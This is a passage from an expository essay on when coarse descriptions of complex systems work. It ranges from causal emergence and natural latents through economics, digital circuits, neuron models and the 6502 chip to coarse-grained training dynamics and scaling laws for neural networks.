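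Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, objects to the very idea that grouping fine states adds causal power. Putting a system into a group of states also puts it into one of the fine states in that group, so both descriptions refer to the same physical intervention. If grouping added causal power, something at the fine level should change too, but only the description changes. Dewhurst concludes that Hoel has found a useful way to measure when a coarse description is more informative. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, likewise found little that an orthodox reductionist would dispute, although Hoel replied in *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory.

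### Real patterns

A unit might be real without having any causal power beyond that of its parts. In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description that is shorter than a complete list of the details and that people can use to make predictions.

Dennett's main illustration was the Game of Life, the grid of cells in which gliders travel diagonally. Suppose a grid of 100 by 100 cells contains only one glider. Listing which cells are on takes 10,000 bits, while giving the glider's position, direction and current shape takes about 18. Predicting the grid 40 steps later cell by cell means applying the rule 400,000 times. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so someone who recognises it can move it ten cells along instead. If the path is clear, both methods give the same answer.

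The glider doesn't override the rule for individual cells. In Kim's terms, the cells are sufficient for everything that happens on the grid. Yet treating the glider as a unit simplifies description and calculation whatever anyone thinks, and people who had never heard of gliders could discover this. Dennett's standard avoids the exclusion argument because it doesn't require a real pattern to cause anything beyond what its parts cause.

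Most useful patterns give less reliable predictions. On a crowded Game of Life grid, predictions based on gliders will sometimes be wrong, and a more accurate description will usually be longer. Dennett accepted that one person might prefer a short description with more errors and another a longer one with fewer. He thought no further fact would settle which of them had found the true pattern.

James Ladyman and Don Ross set a stricter standard, which Dewhurst uses to interpret causal emergence. They require a pattern to support predictions from at least one physically possible point of view and to describe something more efficiently than a complete list would. Some aspect of the system must also be impossible to track without the pattern. This last condition is harder to apply. In the Game of Life, someone who calculated every cell could predict which cells will be on, but they would also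 have to recognise a glider to predict that one will reach the corner.

### Natural latents

If units are real patterns, different observers might be expected to find the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that some concepts must carry over between observers under certain conditions. A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Given two observations, X₁ and X₂, a latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

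- **Mediation:** once we know the latent, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. Thermometers in two distant regions of the gas give the same reading, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one region by studying those in the other.

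Suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. The theorem is that Alice can be sure of working out her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof for the exact case starts by fixing the value of Bob's latent, which makes X₁ and X₂ independent. If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same answer. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing Bob's latent also fixes Alice's.

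For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice can translate from that latent to hers only if X₁ determines hers. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. The two results usually agree unless the coin is nearly fair. After seeing the second batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first result. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

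In Hoel's four-state system, whether the system is in the group of three or in the fourth state is an exact natural latent. We can determine this from either the present state or the next one, and once we know it, knowing the present state doesn't help us predict the next. This holds however often an experimenter sets the system to each state, so it supports the grouping without assuming equal weights. Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate natural latents wherever part of a system changes slowly while the rest mixes quickly. In a nearly decomposable system, the slow part would be which group the system is in.

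Many pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree nine days out of ten. Every combination of reports sometimes occurs, so any summary that can always be determined from either report alone must be the same every day. A summary that never changes can't explain why the stations usually agree.

The theorem also assumes that the observers agree on the probabilities of the observations and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and that each observer's latent accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Real people rarely meet these conditions exactly.

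Even if they did, the theorem would show only that Bob's latent contains the information needed to work out Alice's, not that he has her concept. That information might be mixed with much else, and extracting it might take a complicated calculation. Wentworth and Lorell expect on intuitive grounds, but don't prove, that minds with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these carry no more information than is needed to connect the observations. They also point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that people divide up the world in similar ways before they learn the words. Shared biology could explain this similarity as well as natural latents could.

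### Found or chosen?

Marshall and colleagues take the strongly realist view that a system's own causal structure determines its boundaries and level of detail. They use integrated information, which measures how much dividing a system into parts would change the constraints that its elements place on its past and future. They hold that the right units are those at which this quantity peaks, regardless of what an observer wants to know, and they report such peaks in a simple model of cell division in yeast. But this result depends on choosing integrated information over other measures, such as effective information or description length, which could pick out different units.

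On the rival view, units depend on the investigator's purposes. The philosopher Holly Andersen, whom Dewhurst cites, holds that people with different interests can divide the world into different patterns, all of them genuine. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) build this into a formal definition of emergence as the improvement of a chosen property under a chosen coarse-graining map. Whether a system is emergent is therefore a meaningful question only once both are specified. More than one map may be best for a given property.

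Liu and Zhang's examples show how little this leaves to the researcher once the choices are made. They reduce two networks of 450 nodes to nine communities each and measure how well connected the results are. All three measures rise in one network and fall in the other, although the reduction in size is the same. A researcher's decision to care about connectedness therefore doesn't determine whether the measures rise or fall.

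The same is true of natural latents. Someone has to choose which two regions of the gas to compare. If the regions touch, molecules crossing between them create connections that temperature doesn't account for. The enquirer's purposes therefore help determine which units are worth looking for, but the enquirer can still be wrong about whether a proposed unit works.

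## How units break down: economies, circuits and neurons

Some simplifications fail from the start, such as treating total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease or averaging a turbulent flow over its small eddies. Others work well for years before the detail they leave out begins to matter.

### One consumer for a whole economy

Many economic models treat all the households in a country as one consumer, the *representative agent*, who receives the country's whole income and decides how to spend it. Such a model leaves out who has the money. In 1953 the economist William Gorman worked out when this does no harm. At given prices, each household's spending on each good must have the form

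spending = a + b × income.

The starting amount a can differ between households, but b, the share of each extra dollar spent on the good, must be the same for all. Total spending then depends only on total income, so moving money from one household to another doesn't change it.

Suppose instead that household A spends $100 plus 50 cents of every dollar of income on food, while household B spends $300 plus 10 cents of every dollar.

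| Income of A | Income of B | Food bought by A | Food bought by B | Total spent on food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $600 | $400 | $1,000 |
| $1,200 | $800 | $700 | $380 | $1,080 |
| $800 | $1,200 | $500 | $420 | $920 |

Total income is $2,000 in every row, so no function of total income can give all three answers. But if the two households had always had equal incomes, an economist would have found that total food spending was exactly $400 plus 30 cents per dollar of total income. That formula would work until the split changed. If the government then gave $100 to one household, the formula would predict $30 more spending on food, but the true increase would be $50 if A got the money and $10 if B did. Real households differ in this way too, since richer ones usually spend less of an extra dollar on food.

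Economists might still hope that a large economy of sensible consumers behaves roughly like one sensible consumer. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the early 1970s that nothing guarantees this. They studied excess demand, the amount by which demand for each good exceeds supply at given prices. For a single consumer, the theory of rational choice restricts how demand can respond to prices. For a whole economy with at least as many consumers as goods, almost all of those restrictions disappear. As long as no price gets too close to zero, any continuous pattern of excess demand is possible if it meets two conditions:

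- doubling every price and every income leaves it unchanged; and
- the excess demands, valued at current prices, add up to zero.

An economy of perfectly rational consumers can have several sets of prices at which all markets balance, and prices may not settle at any of them.

The theorem allows any mixture of tastes and possessions, however contrived, so it doesn't show that demand in real economies is this irregular. In some mixtures, total demand is more regular than individual households' demand. Werner Hildenbrand proved in 1983 that if households have the same tastes and each higher income is rarer than the one below it, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even if some households would buy more. But this result depends on how incomes are distributed, which the representative agent leaves out.

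In a 1992 article, *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Alan Kirman argued that economists should stop using a single representative agent to stand for an economy's households. Even when such an agent reproduces the economy's past choices, it may respond differently from the real households when a policy changes. It may also prefer one of two policies when every household prefers the other.

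Economists have since built models with many different households, and these support the single consumer in some cases but not others. In a 1998 model by Per Krusell and Anthony Smith, households differed in wealth and employment, yet average wealth alone predicted the economy's path almost perfectly. The households that owned most of the wealth saved nearly the same share of any extra dollar, so Gorman's condition almost held for them. Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante got a different result in 2018 with a model in which many households have little ready cash and quickly spend what they receive. In a standard model with one consumer, a cut in interest rates raises spending almost entirely by making saving less attractive, but in their model most of the rise came from higher earnings. Kirman was right that the single consumer has no general justification, but it can still be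 a good approximation for some questions, such as how total savings grow.

### When policy changes the relation

In 1958 A. W. Phillips found, in records going back to 1861, that British wages had generally risen faster when unemployment was low. American prices in the 1960s followed a similar pattern. Some economists concluded that a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted slightly higher inflation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual averages show how unemployment and inflation moved afterwards.

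| Year | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1971 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned in the late 1960s that the pattern depended on what people expected. With invented numbers, their idea is

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (5 − unemployment),

with everything in percent. As long as people expect 1% inflation, unemployment of 5% goes with inflation of 1%, and unemployment of 3% with inflation of 2%. An economist who plotted these points would see a stable line. But suppose the government uses the line to hold unemployment at 3%, and people come to expect whatever inflation they saw the year before. Inflation is then 2% in the first year, 3% in the second and 11% in the tenth.

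Robert Lucas generalized the point in 1976, in what is called the *Lucas critique*. People's decisions depend on the policies they expect, so a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another. The critique also applies to the rule in the example, since people who saw inflation climb every year would stop expecting last year's figure to repeat.

The 1970s were not a clean test, because sharp rises in the price of oil in 1973–74 and 1979 pushed up both inflation and unemployment. But the pattern had already shifted before the first rise. Unemployment was about the same in 1971 as in 1963, while inflation was more than three times as high. It is less clear how often the critique matters in practice. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the published literature in 1995 and found very little evidence of economic models failing for this reason.

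Economists responded by building models from tastes and technology, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. They often gave those tastes to a representative agent, which brought back the earlier problem. In the two-household example, "30 cents of every dollar goes on food" looks like a fact about tastes. If a new tax system gave A 70% of all income instead of half, the figure would rise to 38 cents, even though nobody's tastes had changed.

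### Gates that ignore noise

Engineers can do something economists can't, which is to build the parts so that the coarse description holds. A logic gate takes in voltages and puts out a voltage, but a designer thinks of them only as 0s and 1s. One long-used family of 5-volt chips follows these rules:

| | Counts as 0 | Counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage a gate may put out | 0.4 V or less | 2.4 V or more |
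| Voltage a gate must accept | 0.8 V or less | 2.0 V or more |

The gap of 0.4 V between each output limit and the matching input limit is the *noise margin*. If interference adds 0.3 V to a 0 that leaves one gate at 0.4 V, the next gate receives 0.7 V, still registers it as a 0, and outputs a voltage within the output limits. Errors therefore don't build up along a chain of gates. In a chain of amplifiers that each copied their input exactly, ten disturbances of 0.3 V in the same direction would add up to 3 V.

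In the transistor circuit that Méloux and colleagues simulated, a voltage within half a volt of zero counts as 0, a voltage within half a volt of 5 V counts as 1, and any other voltage has no digital meaning. One of their deliberately broken versions adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 V. A wire that should be at 5 V is then in the range for 1 only about 26% of the time, so the digital description usually doesn't apply to it.

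Signals also have to cross the forbidden range whenever they change, so designers make circuits wait for a clock tick before reading a wire, by which time the voltage should have settled. But a signal from outside, such as a key press, can arrive at any moment. If it changes just as a storage circuit reads it, the circuit can hover between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time. Waiting longer before using the result rapidly reduces the chance that the circuit is still hovering, but never to zero.

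The rules hold only for the conditions the designers planned for. In the main memory of most computers, each bit is a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to renew it many times a second. As manufacturers packed the cells that hold these charges more tightly, very frequent use of one row began to disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 that they could cause errors this way in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In the digital description, reading one part of memory can't alter another, and that had been true as long as programs used memory in ordinary ways.

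A circuit can also follow its digital description perfectly and still reveal a secret. Suppose a device checks an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer when the first letter is right, so someone who can time it precisely can find the letters one by one, in at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion. The device's answers are all correct, but the interface leaves out time, just as it leaves out heat in Thévenin's theorem. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that the running time of real encryption programs could reveal their secret keys, and programmers now often write such code so that its running time doesn't depend on the key. Memory chips need a different kind of repair, because their digital description has become false.

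Engineers accept the drawbacks of noise margins and clocks because clean boundaries let them improve one part of a system without redesigning the rest. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, recalls that chip designers who exploited the quirks of one manufacturing process gained an advantage, then lost it when the next process arrived. Beniaguev's hunch is that evolution favours clean boundaries for a similar reason. The best example of such a boundary in the brain is the spike, a brief electrical pulse that a neuron either sends or doesn't.

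### The neuron as a summing point

The usual simple model of a neuron relies on this all-or-nothing output. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total is high enough. Because the model has no shape or size, neuroscientists call it a *point neuron*. Real neurons receive thousands of inputs along branches called dendrites, where one input can change the effect of another.

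One reason inputs don't simply add up is that each opens channels in the cell's membrane, and the current through these channels weakens as the voltage rises. In a small patch of membrane where an input can raise the voltage by at most 60 mV, the rise is 60g/(1 + g) mV, where g is the conductance of the channels the input opens divided by that of the channels that are always open. Two inputs with g = 0.01 each produce 1.18 mV together, only 1% less than the sum of their separate effects. Two inputs with g = 1 each produce 30 mV alone but only 40 mV together. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (2026) therefore describes the point neuron as the limit of weak input, not as a general account of what neurons compute.

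Other mechanisms make inputs reinforce one another. NMDA receptors, which are common at excitatory synapses, let much more current through when the membrane around them is already active. A synapse with these receptors therefore has a larger effect when its neighbours have just been active.

#### How large a network one neuron needs

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how much a neuron differs from a simple sum of its inputs. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the rat's cortex for more than 200 hours of simulated time, then trained artificial neural networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the model neuron would fire. They counted a network as good enough if it scored at least 0.991, where the score is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike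 higher than a random one without.

| Model neuron | Smallest reported network that fitted well | Input history used |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum with leakage over time | One hidden unit | 80 ms |
| Detailed neuron without NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units | 43 ms |
| Detailed neuron | Five to eight layers; the first success had seven layers of 128 | Up to about 150 ms in the first success |

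ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, puts this at roughly 600 to 900 point neurons per cortical neuron. Removing the NMDA receptors made the biggest difference, but even without them the neuron was much harder to imitate than a simple sum. The cell's shape also mattered, since the neuron became easier to imitate when the researchers confined the synapses to a smaller part of the dendrites.

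A separate test used one branch of another neuron, with nine synapses. Activating them in order from the tip towards the cell body had a different effect from activating them in reverse, so the number of active inputs didn't determine the response. A network with four hidden units reproduced the difference, although it had been trained only on random patterns.

How complicated a neuron looks depends partly on the network used to imitate it. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same detailed model with a network whose internal variables fade slowly, as a neuron's own voltages do. It reached the required score with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, and a version that first grouped neighbouring synapses into branches needed about 8,000. The 2021 network needed about ten million, so much of its size came from a poor match between its design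 and the neuron. The smaller network still needed between ten and twenty internal variables and strongly nonlinear mixing of the inputs, so it doesn't justify going back to the point neuron model.

The level of detail needed also depends on what someone wants to predict. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel described a similar neuron in 2003 as a network with two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Studies of that period tried to match a neuron's average firing rate, which is much easier to predict than the timing of each spike to the millisecond.

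Human neurons may be even less like a simple sum. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks of a given depth imitated models of human neurons less well than they imitated models of the corresponding rat neurons. It also describes human dendrites that respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. No weighted sum with a threshold can do this, because if each input is enough alone, the two together must be enough. As *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* notes, the evidence that a single neuron can use this response to compute comes from a model, though experiments constrained that model.

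#### Whether it matters in a network

These results don't prove that brain models need such detailed neurons. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a simulated neuron, not a living cell, and drove it with random inputs. A brain may use only part of what its neurons can do.

Some evidence favours the simple model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a simulation of 230,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex, about 50,000 of them modelled in detail. When the researchers replaced the detailed neurons with point neurons, the results were consistent with the original ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a large piece of cortex, but most of the neurons in the first version were already point neurons. Two models can also produce similar overall network activity even if their individual cells compute different things.

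*Learning to combine top-down context and feed-forward representations under ambiguity* cites work in which the interactions between dendrites were strong in isolated conditions but became less distinct when the neuron received as much input as it would in a living brain. In the simpler behavior that remained, input to the upper dendrites raised or lowered the neuron's response to its other inputs instead of just adding to them.

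Measurements from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, suggest that interactions are stronger at higher input. *A concise mathematical description of signal transformations* gives the peak response of a set of dendrites as roughly 0.55x + 1.48x², where x is the strength of the input relative to a reference level. At a tenth of the reference level, the first term is almost four times the second, while at the reference level the second is 2.7 times the first. The experimenters stimulated many incoming fibres at once, which may explain why they saw no blurring, since inputs in a living brain arrive more scattered in time. The point neuron is probably a safe model for weak input and for questions about average activity, but it is a poor guide to what one neuron can do with a burst of well-timed signals.

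Neuroscientists also treat whole brain regions as points when they draw the brain as a network. Pessoa (2024), in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, finds this odd, because the points in a network differ only in their connections, whereas anatomists divide the brain into regions largely because they think the regions do different things. Network maps have still been informative. For example, researchers have used them to identify a small group of highly connected regions that are also closely linked to one another.

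### A chip that neuroscience could not explain

Neuroscientists cannot easily tell whether they have found the right units, because nobody knows the correct answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the field's standard methods on a system whose organisation engineers already know, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers and game consoles. Its 3,510 transistors form gates, which in turn form larger units such as adders and registers (small stores for numbers). A simulation reconstructed from photographs of the chip gave them the state of every transistor at every moment while the processor started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

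They first disabled one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to only one or two games. These transistors do simple, general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, which one game happened to need during start-up and another didn't. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that some of them were there specifically to run *Donkey Kong*.

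Other methods gave similarly misleading results:

- **Tuning:** A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, as some neurons follow features of an image. None of the five that Jonas and Kording examined had any direct role in setting the brightness.
- **Rhythms:** Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.
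- **Influence between areas:** Jonas and Kording checked whether past activity in one area helped to predict later activity in another. This correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.
- **Shared patterns:** Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Neither reveals how the chip carries out an instruction.

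Jonas and Kording already had complete data on the chip, so more data would not have helped. Méloux and colleagues later tested descriptions of the same chip in terms of gates and of instructions, and these passed when the researchers set the registers and compared the results of single instructions. So the chip has valid coarse descriptions, but the methods Jonas and Kording tried could not find them.

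The choice of tasks was partly responsible. Starting a game uses most of the chip's functions at once, so damage to an adder and damage to a register can look the same from outside. Jonas and Kording think that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They also used fairly basic versions of the methods. Brains differ from processors in many ways, such as having many types of cell and often being able to compensate for damage. But Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect the methods to work better on a brain, which is harder to record from and experiment on.

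They suggest that someone who already understood binary arithmetic could search the chip for an adder by controlling the inputs to a small region and checking its outputs. The researcher would first need the idea of an adder, which the recordings did not provide.

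## Coarse laws for the training of neural networks

Engineers designed the 6502's adders and registers, so somebody already knew what its units were. But nobody designs the internals of a trained neural network, which can contain billions of numbers that a program adjusts. Researchers can read and change all of these numbers and know the exact rule that produced them, but they still have to find a coarse description that works.

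An artificial neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. It consists of many simple elements called neurons. Like the point neuron, each takes a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes the total through a simple function. The *weights* in these sums are adjustable and usually start at random values. To train the network, a developer chooses a *loss*, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A program calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. These slopes make up the *gradient*. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the whole process many times. The *learning rate* sets the size of the steps.

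If a few totals could predict how training will go, nobody would need to follow every weight.

### Two weights, one output

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, start with a network that has only two weights, a and w. Its output is u = aw, the desired output is 2, and the loss is ½(u − 2)². If the training steps are very small, the weights change at the rates

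da/dt = (2 − u)w and dw/dt = (2 − u)a, so du/dt = (2 − u)(a² + w²).

The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but during training the output starts to rise at a rate of 2 from the first pair and 4.25 from the second. It reaches 1.9 after 0.74 units of time from the first pair and 0.47 from the second. The current output is not a closed summary, because it doesn't determine how the output will change next.

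The missing quantity is K = a² + w², which changes at the rate 4u(2 − u). The current values of u and K determine their future values, so the pair is closed. But this description is no smaller than the original, because it replaces two weights with two other numbers.

### Fifteen averages for 720 weights

Larger networks can do better. Wang and colleagues' main example has 240 neurons with three weights each, and its output for an input x is the average over all neurons of

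a × max(0, wx + b).

A neuron is "on" for an input x if wx + b is positive. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The researchers trained the network to output 0.65, −0.35 and 0.55 for the inputs −1, 0 and 1.

They sorted the neurons into groups according to which of the three inputs switched them on. Three groups had members. Within a group, the errors in the output affect every neuron in the same way:

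da/dt = pw + qb, dw/dt = pa, db/dt = qa,

where p and q depend on the errors and are the same for the whole group. The product aw then changes at the rate p(a² + w²) + qwb, which contains only other products of two weights. The same is true of the group averages of these products, so they have closed equations of their own. Five averages per group are enough, those of aw, ab, wb, a² + w² and a² + b².

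These 15 numbers replace 720, and Wang and colleagues found that they reproduced the network's outputs during training to about 13 decimal places. A standard approximation, which holds the counterpart of K at its starting value, drifted from the true outputs. The 15 equations are the same for any number of neurons. In randomly initialized networks of 60 to 1,920 neurons, quadrupling the number of neurons roughly halved the typical distance from a common path.

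The result holds only while no neuron switches on or off for a training input. A neuron that did so would move to another group, and its individual weights can't be recovered from the averages. The test covered a short stretch of training in which this never happened. Wang and colleagues also don't claim that five averages are enough for the smoother functions that many language models use instead of a sharp on/off switch.

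Another limit is that the 15 averages determine the outputs only for the three training inputs, and people train networks mainly to use them on new inputs. Each neuron puts one bend in the graph of the network's output, and each bend has a position and a change of slope. Reproducing the whole graph exactly therefore takes at least two numbers per neuron, or 480 for this network, which is two thirds of the number of weights. An approximate summary might need far fewer.

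### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a broader theory to emerge, which they call *learning mechanics*. (The lead author is Jamie Simon, not Herbert Simon.) It would predict coarse statistics of training, much as statistical mechanics does for a gas. They give five lines of evidence:

1. Some simplified networks have exact solutions. For example, a network whose layers only multiply and add tends to learn the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later.
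2. Networks often become easier to describe as they grow. With infinitely many neurons in a layer, a theorist can follow the distribution of neurons instead of each one.
3. Some measured totals obey simple laws.
4. Theorists have worked out how settings such as the learning rate should change with the size of a network. Developers can therefore tune a small network and reuse its settings in a large one.
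5. Networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations, which resembles universality in physics.

One law of the third kind concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. When each step uses all the training data, sharpness typically rises and then levels off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than before. In a real network, these growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which reduces the sharpness. A learning rate of 0.01 therefore keeps the sharpness near 200, regardless of how the individual weights change.

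The evidence for separate regularities like this one is good, but it is less clear that they will combine into one theory. The best-understood solvable networks either can represent only linear relationships or barely change their internal representations during training. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a general framework for networks without these restrictions.

Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that today's networks offer far more to measure, that many more people are working on the problem, and that other sciences took decades too. Another objection is that large language models are too complicated to explain from first principles. They agree that explaining them will take a long time, but point out that partial theories already help developers choose settings. A third is that the field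 really needs a theory of data. They think such a theory and a theory of training belong together.

Another objection is that a theory of weights is too detailed to capture the high-level behaviour people care about. Simon and colleagues reply that networks need study at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. That seems right as a research plan, but it doesn't show that the study of behaviour will need a theory of weights. It might not, just as ecologists manage without quantum mechanics.

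The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. They answer that theory is already useful, that people will probably keep working alongside AI, and that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can follow. The second point is a forecast and the least secure of their replies.

### Scaling laws

The best-known coarse laws of training relate a network's loss to its size. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of the number of weights, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while the network's width and depth hardly mattered.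 The exponent for size was about 0.076, so ten times as many weights lowered the loss by about 16%.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) used over 400 models to fit the formula that became standard:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The two numbers N and D represent billions of weights and an enormous body of text.

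The formula can also be used to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data, since the computation needed is proportional to N × D. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of data to weights is constant, so a developer with four times the computation should double both. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing size much faster than data. The 2022 researchers tested their advice by training Chinchilla, which used the same computation as the earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the weights and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work traced the conflict between the two laws to details such as which weights to count and how to tune small models.

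Such laws can forecast well under steady conditions. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small models of particle-physics data, then trained five more models with up to 113 times as much computation. All five losses were within 0.7% of the forecast.

The 2022 formula is less accurate when a model is large for its data or small for it. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, trace this to the assumption that size and data lower the loss independently. Their version raises the sum of the two terms to a power k:

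L = E + (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵏ.

They tested it on two collections of training runs. For models well beyond the fitted range in both size and data, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% in one collection, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in the other. Even errors this small matter because, with the 2020 exponent, doubling a model's size lowers its loss by only about 5%.

The formula also treats all tokens alike, much as total cholesterol combines two substances with different effects. *InfoLaw* (2026) fitted an ordinary scaling law to models with up to 1.2 billion weights and found that its forecasts for larger models were too optimistic. A law that accounted for data quality and repetition stayed accurate up to 7 billion weights.

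Whether a scaling law appears at all can depend on how carefully researchers train the models. Lourie and colleagues trained small models with different settings and kept the best result at each size. They saw no law when they tried four settings per size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. A scaling law therefore describes the loss that good training can reach, which may be well below the loss from a particular training run.

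Theorists still can't generally predict the exponents in advance. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) does so for data, using two measurable properties of text:

1. The remaining uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n⁻ᵞ when a reader knows the previous n tokens.
2. A model needs about n²ᵝ training tokens to detect links between tokens n places apart. (This β measures how fast such links fade with distance, and is not the β in the formula for loss.)
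3. With D training tokens, the model can therefore use links up to a distance of about D^(1/2β), and its excess loss falls as D^(−γ/2β).

This was checked against small language models trained on Wikipedia text, and the exponent was not adjusted to fit. If the result extends to larger models and other data, it would explain one of these laws as well as describe it.

### From average loss to particular skills

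Most people care more about whether a model can do arithmetic or write a working program than about its loss. The average loss can hide whether the model has learned such a skill. If a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.5, the average falls by only 0.00025.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Measuring the loss on a different set of texts could reverse which training data looked better.

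Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They skip the loss and relate accuracy Q directly to computation C:

−ln Q = A/Cᵅ,

with a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. They held the ratio of data to weights fixed and tried the formula on 12 tests. For models with up to 6.7 times the computation of those they had fitted, the average error was about two percentage points. But they fitted the formula only to models that already scored at least five points above chance. It can forecast how a skill will improve once it has appeared, which is an easier task than forecasting when it will appear.

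van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackle the harder task. When small models all score near zero, there is no trend to extend. The researchers therefore give them hints, such as part of a worked solution, and measure how accuracy depends on both the size of the model and the size of the hint. They then extend the pattern to a large model with no hint. One such forecast, for school mathematics problems, used models with at most a thousandth of the target model's computation. It came within three points of the true score of 25.9%, whereas an ordinary law was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

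van Adrichem and colleagues concentrated on cases where some models scored zero and others didn't, which is where ordinary laws do worst. Even so, this is a real advance on waiting for a skill to appear. It does require a test with known solutions, so it can't warn of a skill that nobody has thought to test.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

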